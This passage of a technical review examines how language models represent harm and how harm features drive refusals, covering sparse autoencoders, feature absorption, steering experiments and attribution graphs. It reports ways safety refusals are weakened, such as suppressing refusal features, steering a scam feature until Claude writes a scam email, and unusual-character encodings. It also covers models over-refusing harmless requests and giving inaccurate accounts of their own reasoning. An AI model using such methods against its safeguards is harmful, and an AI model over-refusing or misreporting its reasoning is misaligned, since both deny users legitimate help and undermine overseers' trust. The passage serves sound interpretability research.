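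Average scores are also a bad way to compare dictionaries. Among the dictionaries the team labelled, the one with the fewest safety features had the highest average score (0.38), while the one with the most safety features averaged 0.29. The team's explanation is that only features for the general meaning of a concept passed the filter in the smaller set. Such features are easy to label, so a high average can mean that narrower features are missing.

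Labelling models have usually had safety training, so they may refuse to describe harmful passages, or describe them in vague terms such as "sensitive topics". There seem to be no published cases of this. Weng and colleagues report that QwQ-32B produced garbled text when it interpreted passages of code, but they mention no refusals, and the labels they print for pornography features are frank. Still, refusals would be easy to overlook. The labelling instructions in *Less is Enough* (2026), for example, tell the model to answer "Cannot Tell" if it can't summarise most of the passages, so a refusal could be recorded in the same way as a feature with no clear pattern. Researchers could check whether blank and vague labels are more common among harm features than among other features.

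*Less is Enough* also uses a model to judge, on a scale from "Yes" to "No", whether a feature could reveal a user's toxic intention. The model sees the feature's name and some passages from user queries. A topic feature could easily pass this test because the passages include no news reports or medical texts on the same subject.

All of these labels describe what activates a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) adds what the feature does to the output. In one version, the labelling model receives the feature's activations and the words most associated with its output, then describes the trigger and the effect in a sentence or two. This could distinguish two features that are active on the same accounts of assault, if one makes the language model more likely to write about support for survivors and the other about prosecution.

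### Broad features, narrow features and gaps

Claude 3 Sonnet has narrow harm features, including one for producing biological weapons and one for scam emails, and a broad one that is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. These subjects share little vocabulary, so the model seems to represent something like harm in general as well as particular harms. Templeton and colleagues don't list sexual content among the subjects that activate the broad feature, though "abuse" may include some of it. Someone who tested such a feature only on the six texts could mistake it for one for sexual violence, but would find the mistake by testing it on a text about drug dealing, where it would also be active.

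How finely a dictionary divides harm depends on the SAE as well as on the model. Larger dictionaries divide broad features, such as the San Francisco one, into narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) detects it by training a linear probe on the single most useful feature for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. The paper counts the concept as split if adding a feature raises the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l.

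Splitting does little damage as long as the researcher finds all the pieces. The paper's main subject, feature absorption, is worse, because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks fine. It happens when one concept always implies another. Every text about domestic abuse is also about violence, so suppose its activation is $v + s$, where $v$ is the direction for violence and $s$ is the direction for what is specific to domestic abuse. Both have length one and are at right angles. An SAE can represent this in two ways, and both reconstruct the activation perfectly:

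- With separate features for $v$ and $s$, each at strength 1, the penalty is $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$.
- With a single feature whose direction is $v + s$, at strength 1, the penalty is $\lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda$.

If a sparse autoencoder has one feature for violence and another for domestic abuse, training favours the solution with the lower sparsity penalty, in which the domestic abuse feature absorbs the violence direction. The violence feature then stops activating on texts about domestic abuse, although it still activates on texts about muggings and wars. Its top-activating examples would not reveal this gap.

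Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B, using first letters because the right answer is always known. A feature for words that start with S was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the S feature's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it added about the same amount of that information. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

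"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its measure probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature is only weakened. The paper didn't test harm features, but they are likely to show absorption too, because violence, abuse and sexual content include many specific concepts that imply general ones, which is the condition that causes absorption.

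If the "sexual violence" feature does not activate on the medical text, a feature for clinical examinations may have absorbed the topic. To check, the researcher can train a linear probe for sexual violence, collect the texts that the probe flags but that do not activate the feature, and ablate the other active features one at a time on those texts.

Splitting and absorption both limit what we can conclude from features about the concepts a model "has". A well-tested feature is good evidence that the model represents something close to the concept on the texts where the feature is active. Its inactivity on other texts is weak evidence that the concept is absent there, because another feature may have absorbed it. The number of features for a subject depends mostly on the dictionary, so the 309 pornography features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct don't mean that the model divides pornography into 309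 concepts.

### A test on web addresses

Weng and colleagues used the addresses of 20 pornographic websites to try to separate meaning from surface form. They asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for each site's main function 50 times and recorded how often it classed the site as adult. They also measured three features over the first few tokens after the address.

The layer-26 feature responded to what the sites were, while the two layer-17 features responded to the form of the address. Addresses of real adult sites don't distinguish these two explanations very well, because their form and meaning usually go together, so the team added 20 invented addresses that looked pornographic and 20 ordinary websites. The layer-26 feature barely activated on most of both sets, unlike the two layer-17 features.

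The feature was moderately active on a few of the invented addresses, and in those cases the model was usually confident that the address belonged to an adult site. The team calls this hallucination. Since these sites don't exist, the feature seems to track how the model classifies a site, whether or not that classification is correct.

OnlyFans, a subscription platform well known for adult content, was the exception among the real sites. The model consistently classed it as adult, but all three features barely activated, so a filter built on them would miss it. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model relied on features they had not observed, or that it associates OnlyFans only weakly with explicit content. The second explanation doesn't fit well with the model's confident answers. The first could be a case of absorption, in which a feature for OnlyFans itself encodes that the site is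 for adults. Ablating the features active on that address could test this, but the study measured only activations.

The labels alone would not have distinguished the three features, even though all three scored above 0.4, well above the average. Only the invented addresses showed that one of the two layer-17 features does not represent meaning, since its label describes explicit sexual terms in Chinese, which suggests that it does.

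### Knowledge of violence and a disposition to violence

A language model learns to predict crime reports, war histories and novels, and it could hardly do that well without representing violence. It needs the same knowledge to answer a survivor's question or recognise a threat, so a violence feature isn't necessarily a sign of something violent in the model. Templeton and colleagues make this argument about lying, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They don't think the mere existence of harm features should change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is.

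Activations can mislead in the same way. When the team asked Claude 3 Sonnet harmless questions about itself, such as how it was doing, a feature for AI escaping human control and threatening humanity was among the most active. A model could use such a feature even to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless, so the activation is not necessarily alarming.

Steering doesn't settle what a harm feature represents either. Strongly amplifying a hatred feature made Claude produce racist abuse, interrupted by condemnations of itself for writing it. So the model is capable of such text, but Templeton and colleagues compare the experiment to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist, and say it doesn't mean the model would write this way in normal operation.

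A claim that a model is disposed to violence has to begin with its behaviour. In ordinary use, without being prompted or steered towards violence, the model would have to recommend or choose it more often than a comparable model does, across many kinds of situation. If the feature helps explain this behaviour, it should be more active when the model makes those choices than when it summarises a crime report, and ablating it should make the choices rarer, while ablating a random feature should not.

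Features might still give early warning that fine-tuning has made bad behaviour more likely, a possibility that Templeton and colleagues raise but leave open. If a violence feature became more active on neutral prompts after fine-tuning, that would be a good reason to test the model's behaviour, but the model might only have become more likely to classify what users write as violent.

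## Testing whether a harm feature causes a refusal

A feature can activate on every text about sexual violence and still have no influence on refusals. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues published an early estimate of one feature's influence when Claude 3 Sonnet was given a request about an illegal drug.

### The harm feature behind "cannot"

The request asked how to make methamphetamine, and the reply began with "I". The team then calculated how much each middle-layer feature contributed to "cannot" as the next word. Their formula for attribution is

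$$A_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\,(\ell_{\text{cannot}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a word, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ is the rate at which the difference in scores changes with the activation. The baseline is another possible next word or the average over all words. The feature with the highest attribution was the model's broad harm feature, which covers both drugs and violence.

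The SAE learned the harm feature from ordinary documents, and its training data included no chats with Claude, but the feature seems to have contributed to the model declining a user's request. This suggests that the model's refusals draw on the same general representation of harm that is active when it processes a web page about crime.

The lack of chat data in the SAE's training also weakens the result. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on web text had no good features for refusal, and this one may not either. If "cannot" depended mostly on something like "a user is making a harmful request", and the SAE had no feature for that, the information would have been left in the error term. The harm feature could then have ranked first because the better candidate was missing. Ranking first also doesn't show how much of the total effect the feature accounts for.

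The result is an attribution for one word of one reply, without an ablation to confirm it. In two other examples from the same paper, about a speaker's mood and a state capital, attributions correlated with ablation effects at 0.8. That is encouraging, but neither example involved a refusal.

The meaning of a high score also depends on the baseline. With "can" as the baseline, it means that a feature favours declining over agreeing, but with "won't", it means only that the feature favours one way of declining over another. Templeton and colleagues found that some baselines brought up features only loosely connected to the answer, such as ones for trivia questions.

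They also describe a check for features that are related to the subject but don't contribute to the particular answer. Features for California and Los Angeles mattered when the question was about the capital of the state where a basketball player had played, but had little effect when it was about his team's biggest rival. For the drug request, the equivalent would be a harmless question, such as how hospitals treat a methamphetamine overdose. The harm feature would probably be active there too. If it pushed the model just as strongly towards "cannot" and the model still answered, something else would have to explain why the model treats the two requests differently.

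### Making a model refuse a question about hugging

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, went further and changed the features themselves. They worked on the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. Their starting point was that the early layers seem to work out whether to refuse, the middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and the later layers turn it into a reply. They wanted to know what the early layers respond to, and proceeded as follows:

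1. They calculated the refusal direction at layer 15 from harmful and harmless requests, and scaled it to length one. Call it $\hat{r}$.
2. They ran a new prompt and measured how far the activation at the prompt's last token pointed along that direction: $R = \hat{r} \cdot x^{(15)}_{\text{last}}$.
3. They went back to layer 5 and calculated, for each token $t$ of the prompt, the gradient $g_t = \partial R / \partial x^{(5)}_t$. This is the change at layer 5 that would raise $R$ fastest.
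4. They scored each feature by how well its direction matched those gradients: $s_i = \sum_t g_t \cdot d_i$.
5. They added a high-scoring feature to the prompt's tokens at layer 5 and let the model reply.

They left the reply tokens alone because they wanted to change how the model processed the request without directly pushing it towards particular words.

One prompt was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which Gemma normally answers with cheerful advice. The two highest-scoring features had automated labels about pornographic content and about sexual violence and abuse. The next highest were features for domination, the verb "pursue" and military operations. The lowest-scoring features, which should make refusal less likely, included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings. The scores roughly separate sinister readings of a hug from friendly ones, although the relevance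 of military operations is unclear.

The model refused when Lee and colleagues added the sexual content feature or other high-scoring features, and the reasons in its refusals changed with the feature. They also tried this on a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium and on one about getting a client to pay for a service. For comparison, they added the refusal direction by itself.

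| Prompt | What they added | Reason the model gave for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging | Sexual content | It should not generate sexually explicit content |
| Hugging | Sexual violence | It won't help with hugging someone in a harmful way |
| Hugging | Domination | Hugging without consent is assault |
| Hugging | Refusal direction | Hugging requires consent, and customs differ |
| Bacterium | Infectious disease | The bacterium might be a dangerous pathogen |
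| Bacterium | Refusal direction | Bacteria can cause serious illness |
| Payment | Scam | Scamming people is illegal and harmful |
| Payment | Refusal direction | Pressuring someone for money could be fraud |

As a control, randomly chosen features were added to the hugging prompt, and these had a smaller effect on $R$ than the top three did. This rules out the idea that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. But most features in a dictionary have nothing to do with harm, so the control can't show whether a harm feature has to match the subject of the prompt. Adding the scam feature to the hugging prompt would have tested this more directly. If that also caused a refusal, the model would be responding to harm of any kind, largely regardless of the prompt's subject.

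These results come from three prompts, which the team wrote by hand to be close to the border between answering and refusing. In the comments, one author calls them "very cherry-picked" and says that the method is sensitive to phrasing and doesn't give very interpretable features for prompts further from the border. The team chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and adding up the gradients over all tokens may hide which words mattered. Yeo and colleagues cite this work as tracing the features that causally activate the refusal direction, but that description is generous, since the work was a two-week research sprint with some later additions.

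The experiment shows that a harm feature can be enough to make the model refuse a borderline request, but not that refusals normally depend on that feature. Arditi had already found a similar result in Llama-2-7B-chat, where a group of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, could induce refusal. The model still strongly refused harmful requests without their usual signal.

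Strengthening a harm feature does not always lead to a refusal. When Templeton and colleagues strongly amplified a feature for scam emails, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an email it would normally have refused to write. A feature for a harmful subject can make a model more likely to write about that subject or more likely to refuse, so we can't predict its effect from its label.

### What would matter and what did matter

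The score that Lee and colleagues used leaves out how active the feature was. Attribution includes it:

$$s_i = \sum_t g_t \cdot d_i \qquad\qquad a_i = \sum_t f_i(x_t)\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$$

The gradient score $s_i$ estimates how much the refusal measure would rise if the feature became slightly more active on every token. The attribution $a_i$ estimates how much the feature contributed to the refusal measure in the actual run. An inactive feature has an attribution of zero, even if its gradient score is high.

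Suppose the hugging prompt is a single token. The sexual content feature has a gradient score of 0.4 but is inactive, so its attribution is 0 and it played no part in how the model handled the prompt. The social gesture feature has a gradient score of −0.3 and is active at strength 10, so its attribution is −3, which means it helped keep the model from refusing. Adding the sexual content feature at strength 20 would raise the refusal measure by about 8 if the gradient stayed the same.

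Lee and colleagues describe the sexual content feature as "most influential in determining the model's refusal behavior" on this prompt. But Gemma didn't refuse the unmodified prompt, so their ranking supports only the weaker claim that the feature would have been influential if it had been active. The ranking is still useful because it suggests which misreadings would make a model refuse something harmless. To explain an actual refusal, a researcher needs the attribution and then an experiment to confirm it.

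Attribution can be unreliable when a model actually refuses. Lee and colleagues suspect that the refusal measure has levelled off by then, so the gradient carries little information. For example, a refusal measure might rise by 4 for each unit of a violence feature until it reaches 10, and then stay there. If a clearly violent request activates the feature at strength 5, small changes in the feature don't affect the measure. The gradient and the attribution are therefore both zero, even though the feature accounts for the whole 10. Averaging the gradient over all strengths from 0 to 5 gives 2, and multiplying that by 5 gives the correct attribution of 10. This averaging needs several runs instead of one. Without it, a low attribution on an obviously harmful request is poor evidence that the harm feature was irrelevant.

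### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The reasons in the table may not be further evidence of what caused the refusals. When the team added a feature for sexual content, the model's stated reason for refusing was sexual content. But one commenter on the post objected that models seem to settle on a refusal first and generate a justification afterwards, citing a model that was steered into refusing to explain how to make a teddy bear and gave funny reasons for it. A team member agreed that such justifications often don't reflect the real cause, but replied that here the reasons did match the added features.

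There is good evidence that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. It estimated the rough size of the sum along one internal path and worked out the last digit along another. When the team asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

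The rows for the refusal direction are the best check on the reasons in the table. With only the refusal direction added, the model still mentioned fraud when it declined the payment question and illness when it declined the bacteria question, so it could evidently come up with those reasons from the prompt. This makes the matches for the scam and infectious disease features weak evidence that the features supplied the reasons. The match for the sexual content feature is stronger evidence, because the refusal direction alone led to a refusal about consent and customs, with no mention of explicit material.

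Even there, the feature could have had two separate effects. It could have raised the refusal measure $R$, and left information about sex in the prompt's activations for the model to use when it wrote its reasons. The matching text confirms only the second effect. Confirming the first requires measuring $R$, which doesn't depend on anything the model writes. The match would also be more convincing if, over many prompts, people who didn't know which feature had been added could guess it from the refusals.

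### Tracing a refusal through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace all the main steps between a request and a refusal. An ordinary SAE is badly suited to this because it reconstructs the same activation it takes as input, so it shows what is present at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. Tracing a link from one SAE feature to another through an MLP is also complicated because, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain, each feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

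The team used a cross-layer transcoder instead. It takes the input to the MLP at one layer and predicts what the MLPs at that layer and all later layers will add to the stream. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also describes this arrangement. Researchers call the transcoder's units features too, and also interpret them from the texts that activate them. But these features replace the MLPs' computation, so researchers can calculate how strongly one active feature drives another on a given prompt. These estimated effects are the links between features in an attribution graph, which the team prunes to its most important parts. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

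One graph shows why the model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model will advertise either one by itself, so neither word alone explains the refusal. In the graph, features for the two substances activate features for the danger of mixing them. The danger features activate features for harmful requests, which activate features for refusing. The refusal features then make the model more likely to output "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

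The team then tested the graph on the real model. Suppressing the features for the specific danger also weakened the refusal features. Suppressing the harmful-request features changed the reply from a refusal to something like a public safety notice. This fits the graph, since the danger features were still active.

Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how strongly features influence each other in general, rather than on a single prompt. They found that the features driving a general harmful-request feature included ones for assassination, criminals and blackmail, which are active on ordinary documents as well as conversations. They also built graphs for 200 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench dataset and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. From these results, they describe two connected groups of features, one for particular harms and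 one for harmful requests of many kinds. This is the best published evidence that harm features contribute to refusals in a commercial model. Testing whether harm and refusal have separate sets of features requires experiments that vary one without the other.

The team found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. They suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects them to general harmful-request features. This may well be right, but these dictionaries, like Kissane and colleagues' web-text SAE, could also lack refusal features because of their training data. Tracing the same links in the base model would test the team's explanation more directly.

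Another experiment suggests that the topic alone isn't enough to cause a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku had written the word "bomb" in reply to an unusual prompt without refusing. The researchers amplified a bomb-making feature on that word, which activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Amplifying features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts had much less effect, raising the probability of refusal from almost nothing to at most 6% across a wide range of strengths. A violence feature that has no effect on refusals on its own may therefore need to combine with something else, in this case a request for instructions.

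The graphs have large gaps. The team found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the examples it published are successes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a later paper, shows in a toy model that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. Preliminary evidence suggests similar problems in real language models. A direct link from a harm feature to a refusal in such a graph could therefore hide intermediate steps.

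The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show why information moves from one token to another. The bomb-making feature produced a refusal only when the team let those patterns change. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a case where attention was central. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a statement of harmful intent to each question.

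The model still seemed to represent the correct answer in most cases. Harm features on the tokens of harmful phrases interacted with a refusal feature on later tokens and reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The team presents this work as preliminary, and withholding an answer isn't quite the same as refusing. Still, the interaction is a route from harm to refusal that a graph with fixed attention would not show.

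### How a causal test can mislead

One risk is that steering often uses unnaturally high values, though Lee and colleagues stayed fairly close to natural ones. The effect of their top features on the refusal measure peaked at strengths of about 10 to 30, close to the highest activations recorded for those features. But each of those highest activations occurred on a single token in a large collection, and they added that strength throughout the prompt. A real request with sexual content would probably activate the feature strongly on a few words and weakly or not at all on the rest. The bomb-making feature needed a strength ten times its activation at a later point in the same reply. Lindsey and colleagues also needed high strengths when they studied how the model declines questions it can't answer, and they took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. A better test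 would measure the feature's activation on real borderline requests and add only that much.

Reconstruction error can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. Suppose the refusal measure is 5.0 in a normal run. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction lowers it to 3.8, and then strengthening a harm feature raises it to 4.4. Compared with the normal run, the feature appears to reduce refusal by 0.6, when it actually increased it by 0.6. Researchers can avoid this mistake by adding the error term back to the reconstruction, so that only the feature changes, but the error term may have its own effects. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that it often carries a significant share of the causal influence in attribution graphs, especially for complex or rare prompts. Goel and colleagues also found that parts of the error interacted with their refusal feature in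 ways they couldn't yet explain.

Features with similar directions are hard to test separately. If the directions for sexual violence and sexual content overlap, adding the first also adds some of the second, which may cause part of the effect. A feature can also overlap with the refusal direction itself. Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an experimenter adds at layer 5 is still there at layer 15 unless a later layer cancels it. If a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the refusal direction, adding it at strength 20 to the last token raises the refusal measure by 6, even if no later layer responds to the feature. Researchers can calculate this direct effect in advance and subtract it, or add the feature only to earlier tokens. To compare features that are often active together, they can find texts where only one of them is active.

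Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that some redundant features stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, so removing a feature can also have no visible effect. Goel and colleagues found that suppressing their refusal feature mostly restored the correct answers, but suppressing the harm feature did not do so consistently. One of their explanations is that harm detection is spread over several features and layers. A researcher who tested only that harm feature might have concluded that harm detection didn't matter.

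Most of these tests also measure only the first word or two of a refusal, so they don't show whether the model then explains itself, offers help or changes course. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal thoughts, builds graphs for many words of the actual response and ranks features by their average importance across them. In its interventions, removing the refusal direction greatly changed the results on harmful prompts, while removing a random direction as a control made almost no difference. For violent and sexual requests, the same approach could show whether a harm feature affects only the opening words or also the reasons and advice that follow.

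## Telling recognition of harm apart from refusal

In most of the experiments so far, the models refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so a signal for harm looks the same as a signal for refusal. Telling them apart requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

### Four cases and what each predicts

A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can refuse it or answer it. If a harmful request gets an answer, there are two possible reasons, because the model may have recognised the harm or missed it. Leaving out harmless requests that get an answer, this gives four cases:

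| Case | Harm features on the request | Refusal features just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognised and refused | Active | Active |
| Harm recognised but answered | Active | Weak or inactive |
| Harm missed and answered | Weak or inactive | Weak or inactive |
| No harm but refused | Inactive, or active by mistake | Active |

A model that answers a harmful prompt may have recognised the harm or missed it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. If the model recognised the harm, it needs a stronger link from recognition to refusal, but if it missed the harm, it has to learn to recognise it first. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts its test prompts only by whether they call for a refusal and whether the model refused, so its wrongly answered prompts include both cases.

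A harm feature can be active on a history question that the model rightly answers, so its activity alone doesn't show that the model recognized a request as harmful. A signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject is better evidence. An inactive harm feature doesn't rule out recognition, because a more specific feature may be active in its place, which is called absorption.

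### Harm recognised and refused

Yeo and colleagues looked for separate harm and refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refused, they identified the features that most influenced refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were among the most influential in all seven categories.

The team hypothesized that the shared features carry out the refusal, whatever the reason for it, and that the category-specific features represent particular harms such as violence or drugs. They based this division on the results of their interventions. Suppressing the shared features weakened refusals in every category, and it did so more than suppressing the specific features, even those for the category being tested. In Llama, the specific features had little effect by themselves. The team held the shared features at their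 normal values during this test, so this result would be expected if harm features work through refusal features.

The next experiment let the shared features change. The team suppressed the harm features and measured how much activity the refusal features lost on the closing tokens of the prompt, where refusal features are most active:

$$\text{suppression rate} = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{suppressed}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

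Here $A_{\text{normal}}$ is the activation of the refusal features in an ordinary run, and $A_{\text{suppressed}}$ is their activation when the harm features are suppressed. If the first is 50 and the second is 26, the suppression rate is (50 − 26)/50 = 0.48, the average the team found in Gemma. Suppressing random features gave a rate of 0.05, which would lower the activation from 50 to 47.5.

| Model | Suppression rate, harm features | Suppression rate, random features | Drop in probability of opening with "I", harm features | Same drop, random features |
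|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Subtracting the effect of random features from that of harm features leaves 0.43 in Gemma and 0.32 in Llama. Without this subtraction, the two models look equally dependent on harm features. The random set was 100 times larger than the harm set, so the number of features can't explain why harm features had the larger effect.

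Another weakness of the control is that random features would rarely resemble the refusal direction, whereas the team chose all its candidate features, including the harm features, partly for that resemblance. Suppressing the harm features therefore directly removes some of the refusal direction from the residual stream, and that alone could lower the refusal features' activity. A fairer control would use features that resemble the refusal direction equally well but have nothing to do with harm. The suppression also went further than an ordinary ablation, so 0.48 isn't the share of refusal activity that harm features normally supply.

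The names of the two sets may also be wrong. A broad harm feature like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet would land in the shared set even though it represents harm rather than refusal. The experiment is good evidence that some features tied to particular harms influence more general ones, but weaker evidence that all the general ones are about refusing.

### Harm recognised but answered

A chat model's template adds special tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compares the residual stream at the last token of the request with that at the last token of the template. At both positions, the model has access to the whole request, so in principle both could hold the same information.

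The researchers studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. Comparing these averages can't separate harm from refusal, because every harmful request in the comparison was refused and every harmless one was answered. The usual method for finding the refusal direction has the same problem. The researchers therefore tested harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which average each kind was closer to.

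At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests, and the activations for harmless requests that it refused were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the template, both kinds of exception grouped instead by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. The team also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request grouped both kinds of exception by harmfulness in all three models.

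This gives each request two scores, which Zhao and colleagues average over the layers:

$$\text{harm score} = \cos(x_{\text{request}}, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(x_{\text{request}}, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

$$\text{refusal score} = \cos(x_{\text{template}}, \mu_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(x_{\text{template}}, \mu_{\text{answered}})$$

Here $x_{\text{request}}$ and $x_{\text{template}}$ are the activations at the two positions, and each $\mu$ is the average activation for one group of requests at the same position. Suppose a request has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmful average, 0.3 with the harmless average, 0.4 with the refused average and 0.7 with the answered average. Its harm score is 0.3 and its refusal score is −0.3, so it counts as a request that the model recognised as harmful but answered.

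Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered still had positive harm scores. Fine-tuning a model until it accepted harmful requests left its harm scores on new ones almost unchanged. In both this study and the one by Yeo and colleagues, disguising a harmful request could lower refusal signals more than harm signals.

The grouping could partly reflect where the requests came from. The refused harmless questions are from XSTest, and other XSTest questions helped form the harmless average. Questions from the same test set resemble each other in style, which would pull them together regardless of how the model represents their content. The causal tests matter because they don't depend on this grouping alone.

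The team used the averages to compute two directions. The harm direction is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, both taken at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for answered ones, both taken at the end of the template. Adding either direction to harmless requests can cause refusals. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models, and the team suggests that a signal of harm isn't always enough to cause a refusal.

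Since both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals can't show that they represent different things. The team therefore added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". If a direction makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to refuse, the answer should stay "No".

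Adding the harm direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them as "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction changed the answers to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The results were similar with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3.

This is the best causal evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate, but the comparison wasn't quite equal. The team added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the question and the template. Answering "No" to a question is also different from declining a request. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", although the requests were no more harmful than before. A direction for negative answers in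 general would have the same effect.

Zhao and colleagues call their paper an existence proof and say that harm and refusal may be interleaved in other ways. There is already some sign of this in Gemma, where Yeo and colleagues found that harm features also changed on the closing template tokens. They suggest that these features may influence refusal directly there. The end of the request is a good place to look for recognition of harm, but harm features can also appear on later tokens.

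### Harm missed and answered

Weng and colleagues compared how Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct processed an abuse-related request in English and in Hindi. In English, the active features progressed from those for single words to those for exploitation and illegal trade, and the model refused. In Hindi, the exploitation features were weak or absent, and the model did not give a safe reply.

The third case predicts this pattern. The team also tried Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and the model gave safe replies in all three, after a sequence of features much like the one in English. Testing five languages gives better evidence than testing two, but only the Hindi example failed.

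The paper says in one place that the Hindi request failed to trigger a refusal because the model doesn't understand the concepts in Hindi. Its section on limitations is more careful, and describes the analyses as mainly correlational. The weak features and the missing refusal occurred together in one example, and at least two other explanations would fit:

- The model recognised the harm in Hindi through features that the team didn't identify as harm features. The example would then belong to the second case.
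- Both the weak features and the missing refusal came from a general weakness in Hindi. The model might have misunderstood the whole request, and not just its harmful part.

A good first check would be to ask the model in Hindi whether the request could cause harm, as in the test by Zhao and colleagues. A correct answer would suggest that it recognized the harm. Researchers could also strengthen the exploitation features while the model processes the Hindi request, to about the level they reach in English. If the model then refused, a failure to recognize the harm would be a good explanation for why it had answered before. If it still answered, the link between recognition and refusal might be missing in Hindi as well.

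Weng and colleagues ran a few steering experiments, but none on the Hindi request. Amplifying one pornography feature made unsafe replies more common, so it too promoted its subject instead of a refusal. The experiment suggested for Hindi would therefore need features that promote refusal in English, and the team hasn't shown that the exploitation features do.

### No harm but refused

Zhao and colleagues give examples of harmless requests that models refuse. In one, Llama 3 8B refused to give the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company, and suggested a career counsellor. Llama 2 refused such requests even though their harm scores, based on activations at the end of the request, were clearly negative, which indicates a harmless request. The team takes this as support for the idea that shallow features of the wording can trigger a refusal.

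Weng and colleagues have the opposite explanation, which would put the fault in recognition. They report that when models over-refuse, features that are highly sensitive to risk have often activated on harmless text. The hugging experiment with Gemma showed that such a fault is possible, since adding a sexual content feature was enough to cause a refusal.

The two accounts conflict about the cause, but both sets of measurements may be right. A harm feature could be active on the word "sever" while the activation at the end of the question, which reflects the whole sentence, represents the question as harmless. The feature on that one word might then cause the refusal. Weng and colleagues give no figures for their claim, so the evidence from Zhao and colleagues is better for now. Researchers could decide between the accounts by measuring harm features on every token of refused questions and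 of answered questions that contain the same words. If the features were equally active in both groups, they wouldn't explain why the model refused only some of the questions.

Refusals can also stop depending on whether a request is harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four chat models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then in unusual characters, with a template that disclosed the encoding. They define the harm gap as the refusal rate on the harmful requests minus the rate on the harmless ones.

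| Model | Plain text: harmful | Plain text: harmless | Harm gap | Unusual characters: harmful | Unusual characters: harmless | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 points | 99% | 99% | 0 |
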